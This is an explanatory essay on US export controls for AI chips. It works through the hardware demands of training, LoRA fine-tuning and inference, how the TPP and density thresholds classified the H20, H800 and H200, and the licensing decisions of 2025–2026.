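# Do export controls that separate training chips from inference chips survive forward-only fine-tuning?

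## What training, fine-tuning and inference ask of a chip

The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers these controls, has at times allowed exports of chips that are weak in arithmetic but strong in memory, such as Nvidia's H20, on the view that they are more useful for running AI models than for training them. Whether that view holds depends on what hardware each task needs and on forward-only fine-tuning, a family of methods that change a model without the part of ordinary training that uses the most memory.

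A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and predicts the next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. The network represents the text as numbers and multiplies them by these matrices. Training is any process that changes the weights. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, uses a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its skills or behaviour, and one pretrained model can be the starting point for many fine-tuned ones. Inference is running a trained model to score or generate text without changing its weights.

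### Four resources

Any of four chip resources can limit an AI job. Arithmetic speed is the number of multiplications and additions the chip performs per second. Memory capacity is how much data the chip holds close to its processors, which determines how large a model it can hold. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip reads that memory. The interconnect links chips so they can exchange data when a job is too large for one of them.

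*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 295 operations per byte. A job that performs fewer operations than that on each byte it fetches is limited by memory bandwidth and leaves some of the chip's arithmetic units idle. Above that threshold, the limit is arithmetic speed. The threshold is higher for data that come from another chip, because the links between chips are slower than memory. In the textbook's worked example for a Google chip, keeping the arithmetic units busy requires 240 operations per byte when the data come from the chip's own memory and about 4,400 when they come from another chip.

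### What the backward pass adds

In a forward pass, text goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it, called activations, by its weight matrices and passes the result to the next layer. Inference uses only forward passes. Training also compares the prediction with the correct answer to compute an error score, called the loss. Backpropagation then runs a backward pass, from the last layer to the first, to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights.

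The arithmetic follows from the matrix products. Call a layer's incoming activations X, its weights W and its output Y = XW. The forward pass costs one multiplication and one addition per weight and token, hence 2 operations. The backward pass needs two further products of the same size:

- ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Y, the gradient for this layer's own weights;
- ∂L/∂X = ∂L/∂Y · Wᵀ, which carries the error to the layer before.

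That makes 4 operations in the backward pass and 6 in total, compared with 2 for inference. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this count to estimate training compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still calls it the usual convention. The count leaves out attention, the operation by which each token draws on the others, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* estimates that attention dominates at roughly 64,000 tokens for a large model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the count covers only the weights that a token passes through, though memory must still hold all the weights.

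Training and inference differ more in memory than in arithmetic. The formula for ∂L/∂W contains X, so a training run has to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass returns to that layer, or recompute them. It also has to hold the gradients and the optimizer's records. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (momentum) and one of its square (variance). In mixed-precision training, the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers for speed, while the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small changes are not lost to rounding. The table below gives the byte counts from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), and its last column applies them to a model of 13 billion parameters.

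| Item in memory | Bytes per parameter | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 26 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 26 GB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 52 GB |
| Adam momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 52 GB |
| Adam variance, 32-bit | 4 | 52 GB |
| Total for full fine-tuning | 16 | 208 GB |

16-bit inference needs only the first of these rows. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte convention.

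Training also needs memory for activations, and how much depends on the amount of text the chip processes at once. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the weights at 3 GB, the full training state at 24 GB and the activations at about 60 GB, with 32 sequences of some 1,000 tokens in each batch. Checkpointing, which saves a fraction of the activations and recomputes the rest, cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. The figure of 16 bytes per parameter is therefore a minimum. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that full fine-tuning with Adam took up to 12 times the memory of inference. On one Nvidia A100 with 80 GB, they could run a model of 30 billion parameters but fine-tune one of only 2.7 billion this way.

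If a model's training state doesn't fit in one chip's memory, an operator can spread it over many chips. ZeRO, a method proposed by Rajbhandari and colleagues, divides the state evenly, so each of 64 chips holds a sixty-fourth of it. This reduces the memory each chip needs but increases traffic over the interconnect by half. Chips that work on different batches of text also have to average their gradients at every step. With the standard ring method, each of 64 chips training the 13-billion-parameter model would send about 51 GB per step. Slow links can leave most of a chip's computing capacity unused. When Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers with an older way of splitting it, each chip delivered less than 5% of its peak arithmetic throughput.

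### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes most of the training state. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside each weight matrix W it adapts. The model uses W + BA in place of W. B has as many rows as W, A has as many columns as W, and their shared dimension, the rank r, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers against W's 16.8 million, less than 1%. Only A and B need gradients and optimizer records. After training, the developer can add BA into W, and the modified model then runs as fast as the original.

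According to *LoRAFusion* (2025), LoRA cuts the memory needed for weights, gradients and optimizer state from 16 bytes per parameter to little more than 2, a nearly eightfold reduction. Hu and colleagues reported a smaller reduction on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would have needed 2.8 terabytes before the reduction, so their baseline must have used fewer bytes per parameter.

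LoRA still needs a backward pass. The error must pass back through the frozen layers to reach the small matrices, so the chip has to store many of the activations. For the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B, Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods of this type took 6 times the memory of inference, compared with 12 times for full fine-tuning. The saving in arithmetic is modest as well. LoRA skips the gradient for the frozen weights but still has to compute the gradient for each layer's input (∂L/∂X), which leaves about 4 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a rise in throughput from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per chip. The demand on interconnect falls much further if each chip, or each group of chips, holds a full copy of the model, because the copies then exchange gradients only for the small matrices. In the GPT-3 experiment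 those matrices took 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the whole model.

### Reading a prompt and generating text

Inference has two stages with different hardware needs. The model first processes all the tokens in the prompt in parallel (prefill). It then generates the answer one token at a time (decode), because each new token depends on the ones before it.

To generate one token for one user with the 13-billion-parameter model, an H100 running at its peak rates has to read all 26 GB of weights, which takes 7.8 milliseconds. The 26 billion arithmetic operations take 0.026 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle well over 99% of the time. A chip with the same memory bandwidth and a tenth of the arithmetic speed would generate text just as fast. Processing a 2,000-token prompt, however, is limited by arithmetic. The chip reads the weights once, in the same 7.8 milliseconds, and uses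 them for all 2,000 tokens, which takes about 53 milliseconds of arithmetic.

Operators narrow the gap by generating answers for many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. Memory capacity limits the batch size, since each conversation needs its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the tokens so far. *All About Transformer Inference*, from How To Scale Your Model, gives the example of LLaMA 2-13B, whose cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB. Eight Google chips with a combined 128 GiB run out of memory at about 16 such texts, but would need 240 to keep their arithmetic units busy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that memory bandwidth limits the attention step at any batch size, because no two users share a cache.

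The division is a rule of thumb. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found that large batches push generation towards the arithmetic limit, and that very short or very long prompts push prefill towards the bandwidth limit. But under common settings, a chip with little arithmetic capacity and fast, ample memory generates text well and processes prompts slowly.

### The premise as three claims

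The case for letting such chips through while holding back stronger ones combines three claims:

- Confining a country to these chips limits its pretraining of frontier models, the most capable of their time.
- It also limits the modification of models that already exist.
- Buyers of a chip sold for inference will use it for inference.

Each can fail while the others stand, so each needs its own test.

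Pretraining a model takes far more arithmetic than modifying one, so claims about the two need separate treatment. At 6 operations per parameter and token, pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 7.8 × 10²² operations, or two and a half years on one H100 at peak speed. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B by backpropagation with five passes through 1,000 examples. At 400 tokens per example, the average in one of their datasets, that is 2 million tokens, and the same H100 could do the arithmetic in under three minutes. A chip with a tenth of its speed would need less than half an hour. Larger fine-tuning jobs take proportionally more arithmetic, but the main obstacle to a job like this one is the memory needed for 208 GB of training state, plus activations. A rule that limits arithmetic speed does little to add to that obstacle, most of which disappears if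 the fine-tuning method has no backward pass.

The claim about modification matters in practice because anyone can download an open-weight model and change its weights. A group that could never afford to pretrain such a model can start from the finished result. Malladi and colleagues at Princeton University, for example, fine-tuned OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters that they had not pretrained. Chip controls cannot undo the pretraining of a model whose weights are already public, but they can still affect how people modify it if the modification needs hardware that the controls withhold.

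Whether a chip is used for training or inference depends more on its buyer than on its engineering. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's own accelerators are used for both. Ma and Patterson (2026) write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that nobody had yet designed a GPU or accelerator solely for language-model inference. They also describe prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt, as similar to training, because both process many tokens at once and are often limited by arithmetic speed. A chip that can run prefill can therefore run the forward half of a training step without modification. It can also run the backward half if it has enough memory for the stored activations and the training state, though its arithmetic speed limits how fast.

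## How the export rules measure a chip, and why the H20 passed

A chip's use depends on its buyer, so an export rule that applies before the sale has to rely on properties listed on the chip's datasheet. The US rules use the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a technical description and the destinations that require a licence. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022 and rewrote in October 2023. Nvidia built the H20 for Chinese customers after the rewrite. The chip's arithmetic performance is just under the new limits, and the rewritten entry set no limit on memory or interconnect.

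### The 2022 limits, and the A800 and H800

Under the original 3A090, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both an arithmetic limit and an interconnect limit. The arithmetic limit was 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second, with both directions added together. Nvidia advertises the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s, so it reached both limits. The faster H100 did too.

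The transfer rate covered a chip's traffic with other chips but not with its own memory, so memory bandwidth was outside the controls from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) still uses the measure in a lower tier of the list, ECCN 3A991.p, and defines it there as transfer "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories".

A manufacturer could avoid the licence requirement by lowering either figure, and Nvidia lowered the interconnect bandwidth. As commonly reported, the A800 is an A100 with its links slowed from 600 GB/s to 400, and the H800 is an H100 with its links slowed from 900 GB/s to 400. Both kept the originals' memory and the arithmetic speed that matters for AI.

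Slower links slow a training run, though often by less than those figures suggest. Suppose eight H100s in one server train a 13-billion-parameter model and average 26 GB of gradients at every step. With the ring method, each chip sends about 46 GB, which takes 0.10 seconds at the H100's speed (450 GB/s in each direction) and 0.23 seconds at the H800's. If each chip processes 16,000 tokens per step, its arithmetic takes about 1.3 seconds even at peak speed. Chips normally start sending gradients during the backward pass, so most of either transfer can overlap with the arithmetic. Slower links add more time when a model is so big that the operator has to split individual layers between chips, because the chips then exchange activations many times in every pass.

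The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to doubt the interconnect limit within a year. In the preamble to its October 2023 rule, BIS wrote that additional chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it already controlled. The passage names no products, but the A800 and H800 fit it. In the accompanying press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS announced that it was removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter, citing public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security.

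The preamble is inconsistent on this point. When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, BIS replied that it was retaining the parameter in 3A090, but the regulatory text in the same document has no such parameter there. The text instead sets a limit of 150 GB/s in 3A991.p, which BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, and these do not trigger a general licence requirement for China. Exporters have to follow the regulatory text, so from November 2023 a chip's transfer rate no longer affected whether it passed.

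### Total processing performance

The 2023 rule also redefined the measure of arithmetic. Companies had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", so that they could calculate the old figure in several ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, is the basic step of a matrix product. Datasheets count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 and why 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the advertised speed. The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip supports several bit lengths, uses the highest result. Datasheets for many AI chips also list a higher speed for sparse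 matrices, where the hardware skips some of the zeros, but TPP uses the speed for dense matrices.

Multiplying by the bit length keeps TPP comparable across number formats, because a typical AI chip performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,824, more than three times 4,800.

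The TPP formula leaves out memory and the links between chips. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore generate text at very different speeds, and a manufacturer can add memory bandwidth without raising a chip's TPP.

### Performance density and the two tiers

BIS kept 4,800 as a limit on TPP and added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in modern processors. Memory dies do not count towards this area, so adding memory does not raise the TPP or lower the density.

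The Bureau of Industry and Security added this measure to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by ordering more, smaller ones. If an H100, whose die is commonly given as 814 square millimetres, were divided into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800. But the area would shrink in proportion to the TPP, so each chip would keep the H100's density of 19.4 and still need a licence. Dividing it into ten would avoid the licence requirement, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,582 and density only matters from a TPP of 1,600. The buyer would then have to link ten chips to match the performance of one H100.

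The rewritten 3A090 has two tiers, each with two alternative tests. A chip falls into a tier if it meets both conditions of either test.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notification |
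| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notification |

For chips in the lower tier, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies BIS before shipping, and the government has 25 days to decide whether the sale may proceed under the exception or needs a licence. BIS described these chips as less powerful, but said a sufficiently well-resourced actor could still use them to train large-scale AI systems. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800. Those with a TPP of 4,800 or more qualify for the notification procedure, which at the time affected a small number of high-end gaming chips.

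### The H20 against the limits

Commonly reported specifications give the H20 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and a die of about 814 square millimetres. Nvidia is generally understood to have used the H100's die with most of the arithmetic units disabled. The calculation is short:

- TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368
- performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 falls outside the upper tier because its TPP is less than half of 4,800 and its density is less than half of 5.92. It comes much closer to the lower tier. Its density is within the range of 3A090.b.1, but its TPP is 32 points below the minimum, and its TPP is within the range of 3A090.b.2, but its density is about 0.3 below the minimum.

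A moderate error in the reported die area would not change the H20's classification, because the density would reach 3.2 only if the die were as small as 740 square millimetres. But if the chip performed 150 trillion operations per second instead of the reported 148, its TPP would be 2,400 and the exporter would have to notify BIS. Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence until the US government required one in 2025, which suggests that the classification was correct.

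The H20's TPP is so close to 2,400 that it also suggests Nvidia designed the chip around the rule. On an 814-square-millimetre die, the H20 has nearly 99% of the arithmetic that a data-centre chip could have without notification. To come close to a TPP of 2,400 while staying under a density of 3.2, a chip needs at least 750 square millimetres of applicable area. At 500 square millimetres, the ceiling falls to 1,600. Disabled circuits count towards the area because the definition covers the whole die. A designer who wanted the most arithmetic without notification therefore had reason to use a very large die and leave much of it idle.

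The H20 falls outside 3A090 but remains on the control list in a lower tier, 3A991.p, because its 148 trillion operations per second far exceed that entry's threshold of 8 trillion. Restrictions on particular buyers and uses could still apply, but the chip's technical properties alone did not trigger a licence requirement for China.

The following table sets the H20 beside the H100 and the H800. The H800 and H20 columns use commonly reported specifications.

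| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Interconnect | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Peak operations per byte of memory traffic | 295 | 295 | 37 |
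| Licence for China under the 2022 limits | Yes | No | No |
| Licence for China under the 2023 limits | Yes | Yes | No |

To make the H800, Nvidia cut the H100's interconnect speed by more than half but left its AI arithmetic speed unchanged. The H20 has the H100's full interconnect speed but 85% less arithmetic speed. It also has a fifth more memory than the 80 GB H100 and about a fifth more memory bandwidth. The H20 would have passed the 2022 rule too, because that rule restricted only chips that reached both the interconnect and arithmetic limits.

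Running the 13-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the H20 generates a token in 6.5 milliseconds, compared with 7.8 on the H100. But it takes about 350 milliseconds to process a 2,000-token prompt, compared with 53 on the H100. Pretraining is slower on the H20 in the same way as prompt processing.

A buyer can make up for the H20's limited arithmetic by using more chips. Seven H20s slightly exceed the peak arithmetic of one H100, and together they hold 672 GB of memory and read it at 28 terabytes per second. They also cost more to buy and house, use more electricity, and have to exchange data that would stay within a single H100. The density limit was supposed to stop buyers from assembling restricted performance out of weaker chips. It does so for small, dense chips, but for a large chip with little arithmetic, the only obstacle is how many the buyer needs. 3A090 scores each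 chip separately and, unlike a limit on aggregate TPP, does not cap that number.

### Training and inference in the text of the rule

3A090 sorts chips by TPP, by performance density and by whether their makers design or market them for data centres. The words "training" and "inference" do not appear in its text, although people often describe these limits as a line between training chips and inference chips. It covers types from graphics processors and tensor processors to programmable logic, with no separate category for chips that serve finished models.

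The Bureau of Industry and Security did cite training as a reason for the new parameters, heading its explanation with the aim "to ensure ICs for AI training are controlled" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). It argued that some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It also asked the public how to refine the limits so that they covered only chips that would raise concerns for training large-scale AI systems. The rule therefore used arithmetic performance as a proxy for usefulness in training. "Inference chip" fairly describes what a chip like the H20 does best, but 3A090 gave the term no legal meaning.

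BIS did care about inference, however. The same preamble warns about China's use of advanced chips both to develop and to deploy AI models, and deploying a model means running inference. Chips suited to inference could pass because the rules measured only arithmetic.

One of BIS's requests for comment shows that it was concerned with training large models on very large clusters. It asked for technical designs that would exempt a powerful chip from 3A090 if the hardware prevented its use in such clusters. In BIS's example, a product might contain up to 256 AI accelerators with fast links between them, but an outside connection limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The chips might use cryptographic signatures to identify the others in their group. BIS wrote that such a design could keep the chips from training large foundation models with dangerous capabilities "while allowing AI training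 capabilities at a small or medium scale".

A connection of 1 GB/s would obstruct the pretraining of a large model across many such groups. A training run has to send gradients at every step, and a single set of 16-bit gradients for a 13-billion-parameter model would take 26 seconds to send. The limit would hardly affect fine-tuning. The small matrices that Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3 with LoRA took up 35 MB, which could be sent in 0.035 seconds, and 256 well-connected accelerators could do most fine-tuning jobs without any outside connection.

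The proposal was a question to industry and had no legal force. It still matters for the premise's second claim, that restricting chips limits the modification of existing models. BIS justified its 2023 limits by the danger of large-scale training and was willing to consider exemptions that left smaller training jobs possible. Fine-tuning an open-weight model is usually one of those smaller jobs, and BIS did not claim in its explanation of the parameters that the limits would prevent it.

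### The memory control of December 2024

The H20 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. The 2023 rule treated HBM as a warning sign for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. If a Chinese company ordered a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the foundry had to assume that a licence was probably necessary unless it could establish otherwise. HBM had no effect on a chip's score.

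BIS introduced a direct control on HBM fourteen months later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack

A stack that delivers 670 GB/s from 110 square millimetres, for example, has a bandwidth density of about 6 GB/s per square millimetre. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS limited density rather than total bandwidth so that manufacturers could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller memory chips, which was much the same reasoning as in the 2023 rule. Exports to companies headquartered in China face a presumption of denial. A narrow exception covers less advanced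 HBM, below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, that US or allied companies send to packaging plants owned by them or by other allied companies, even when the plant is in China.

In its explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave memory much more weight than the 2023 formulas do. It argued that processors cannot reach their full capability if memory capacity and bandwidth fail to keep pace, and it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) critical to both training and inference at scale. Its immediate aim was to slow China's effort to replace foreign processors with its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM.

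The control applies to HBM as a separate product. It excludes packages that combine HBM with a processor and whose main function is processing. It still covers HBM on a logic chip that serves only as a control interface, so a seller cannot avoid the control by adding a minimal circuit. Once HBM is part of a larger product, the controls on that product apply instead, and BIS considered those controls sufficient.

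The controls on finished chips, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, measure arithmetic and die area. They were sufficient for the H100, whose TPP already required a licence. If the aim was to keep HBM out of China, they were not sufficient for the H20, which passed both. A Chinese company that wanted to buy 96 GB of HBM in separate stacks would have faced a presumption of denial, but it could buy the same amount inside an H20 without a licence, already connected to a working processor and to links of 900 GB/s. The company could not easily use that memory to build its own chips, so the December rule still served its stated purpose. But the rule did not reduce the memory available for running or fine-tuning models on imported H20s, and the thresholds for finished chips did not change again until January 2026.

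## The licensing decisions on the H20 and H200 and the reasons given

In April 2025 the US government blocked H20 sales to China because of the chip's memory and interconnect, which the 2023 limits did not cover. By the end of the year, President Trump had agreed to let China buy the much more powerful H200. The reasons officials gave had less and less to do with the difference between training and inference.

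### April 2025: a licence requirement for the H20

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia wrote in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that achieved its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The requirement applied to exports to China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies based in any of them. Five days later the government added that it would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity.

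Under this test, a chip with the H20's 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth needs a licence no matter how slow its arithmetic is. The government imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia and did not change the published thresholds.

The official reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. US rules have restricted chip sales for such machines since 2022. They define a supercomputer by the total arithmetic speed of the installation, so enough slow chips together can qualify. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), put the threshold at 200 petaflops, or roughly 4,550 H20s, in a letter to the Commerce Department that July. That works out to 44 trillion operations per second per chip, which is the H20's commonly reported speed for 32-bit arithmetic and less than a third of its 16-bit speed.

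A supercomputer can do training or inference, but the public evidence against the H20 concerned training. According to Fidelity, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued on the day Nvidia disclosed the requirement that Tencent was running H20s at a site where it had trained a large model. The think tank said this probably broke the supercomputer restriction. Moolenaar's letter identified the model as Hunyuan-Large but cited the same think tank, so it is not independent confirmation. If the think tank is right, a major buyer trained a large model on a chip commonly called an inference chip.

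### July and August 2025: the H20 returns

On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences for the H20. AMD received similar assurances for its MI308. Reuters (2025) noted that the licence requirement stayed in force.

One reason for the reversal was trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip" in talks with China (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). The United States wanted rare-earth minerals in return. In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chip sales in China (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). Minerals and revenue are reasons to sell China any chip it wants, whether the chip is suited to training or inference.

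Officials also argued that the H20 was too weak to matter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others said that Chinese companies could already get chips as good or better, according to *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*, a report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. Wccftech reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, believed the H20 could help counter Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips.

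Moolenaar claimed the opposite, that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make. Both sides were partly right, because they were weighing different properties. Wccftech gives Huawei's Ascend 910C a reported 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second and up to 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That is more than five times the H20's arithmetic speed but a fifth less memory bandwidth. China therefore already had the better chip for pretraining, but the H20 was better for generating text, which is why Moolenaar's letter stressed high-bandwidth memory.

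Moolenaar also wanted the Commerce Department to compare the H20 with the chips that Chinese companies could actually get in large numbers, because Jeffrey Kessler, the department official in charge of BIS, had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. This argument rebuts Lutnick's even if the 910C is the better chip. It also fits the $16 billion worth of H20s that Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly ordered early in 2025. They would have had less reason to order them if better chips were plentiful, although familiarity with Nvidia's software may explain part of the demand.

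Twenty former officials and policy analysts, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, argued in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) that inference was strategically important in itself. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and the signatories attributed the dramatic gains of the latest frontier models to this use of inference. A country with more inference capacity can therefore get better results from the same weights. The signatories also expected China's military to use H20s and the models that run on them.

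Reinforcement learning, which the letter doesn't mention, strengthens their case. A model generates many rollouts (answers or sequences of actions), a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the weights using the scores. Generating the rollouts is inference, even though it is part of training. A developer can run that part on H20s and the updates on other chips.

The H20 outperforms the H100 at generating text but takes more than six times as long to process a long prompt, so the signatories overstated this point when they wrote that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference. Their claim holds for a reasoning model that reads a short question and writes thousands of tokens, but much less well for one that reads long documents.

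One reply to their argument is that training remains the tighter constraint. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said so in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, published in November 2026 by the Chinese state outlet Global Times. He said that the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for six to twelve months, but that training the next flagship models would be harder because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. Chinese state media have an interest in making the controls look bearable, so the admission about training is somewhat more credible.

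Moolenaar also warned in August that a version of DeepSeek's R1, fine-tuned on American chips for the Chinese military, was now "a feasible option", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. DeepSeek had already pretrained R1, so limits on pretraining would come too late to prevent this. Moolenaar proposed a threshold set slightly above the best chips that China could make in quantity. It would move with Chinese industry's progress and replace the attempt to sort chips by task.

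### December 2025: the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers and collect a 25% fee. He said the sales would help keep US companies ahead of Chinese chipmakers by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, commonly given as 141 GB and 4.8 TB/s. It has the same TPP, 15,824, so it beats the H20 at both kinds of work. With the 13-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, it generates a token in 5.4 milliseconds, compared with the H20's 6.5, and processes a long prompt as fast as the H100. Trump's argument required the H200 to be attractive enough to take sales from Huawei, but did not require anyone to present it as an inference chip.

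Huawei's progress was reportedly the other reason. Moolenaar's December letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted a Bloomberg report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses the newer Blackwell chips. According to the report, they had also considered estimates that Huawei would produce "a few million" 910C chips in 2026. If the finding and the estimates were both right, withholding the H200 would reduce Nvidia's sales while denying China little.

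Moolenaar disputed both findings. He wrote that the Huawei system matched Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips, and that a country's total computing power is what counts in AI development. He added that the 910C's critical components came from Taiwan and South Korea, partly through a Huawei shell company, and that its planned successor, the 910D, was a step backward. In his view, controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory were stopping China from making such chips at scale. Democrats also objected to the decision, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, who said it "risks turbo-charging China's bid for technological and military dominance".

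Huang had long argued that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, and called them a "failure" that had fuelled Huawei's rise. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that he repeated the argument to Congress on 1 December 2026, saying that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market where it can build scale and refine its chips.

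In the short run, whether a ban on Nvidia's chips helps Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei can already sell its whole output, a ban adds nothing to its sales, and lifting the ban gives China more computing power. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites two estimates of Huawei's production in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected 300,000 910Cs, and Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 910Ds. CNAS calculated that the average of the two estimates was equivalent to 390,000 H200s. These figures are far below the "few million" that reportedly influenced the White House, and they support Moolenaar's position.

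Huang's long-run argument is harder to dismiss, since a company with assured customers can invest and learn from their complaints. But China can give Huawei a protected market by limiting imports, even without US export controls. Janet Egan of CNAS has called it an "illusion" that selling chips can trap China inside the American technology ecosystem, and Beijing's handling of the H200 in 2026 supports her view.

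### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Trump's decision into regulation in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Kessler justified it in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) by saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He did not mention training or inference.

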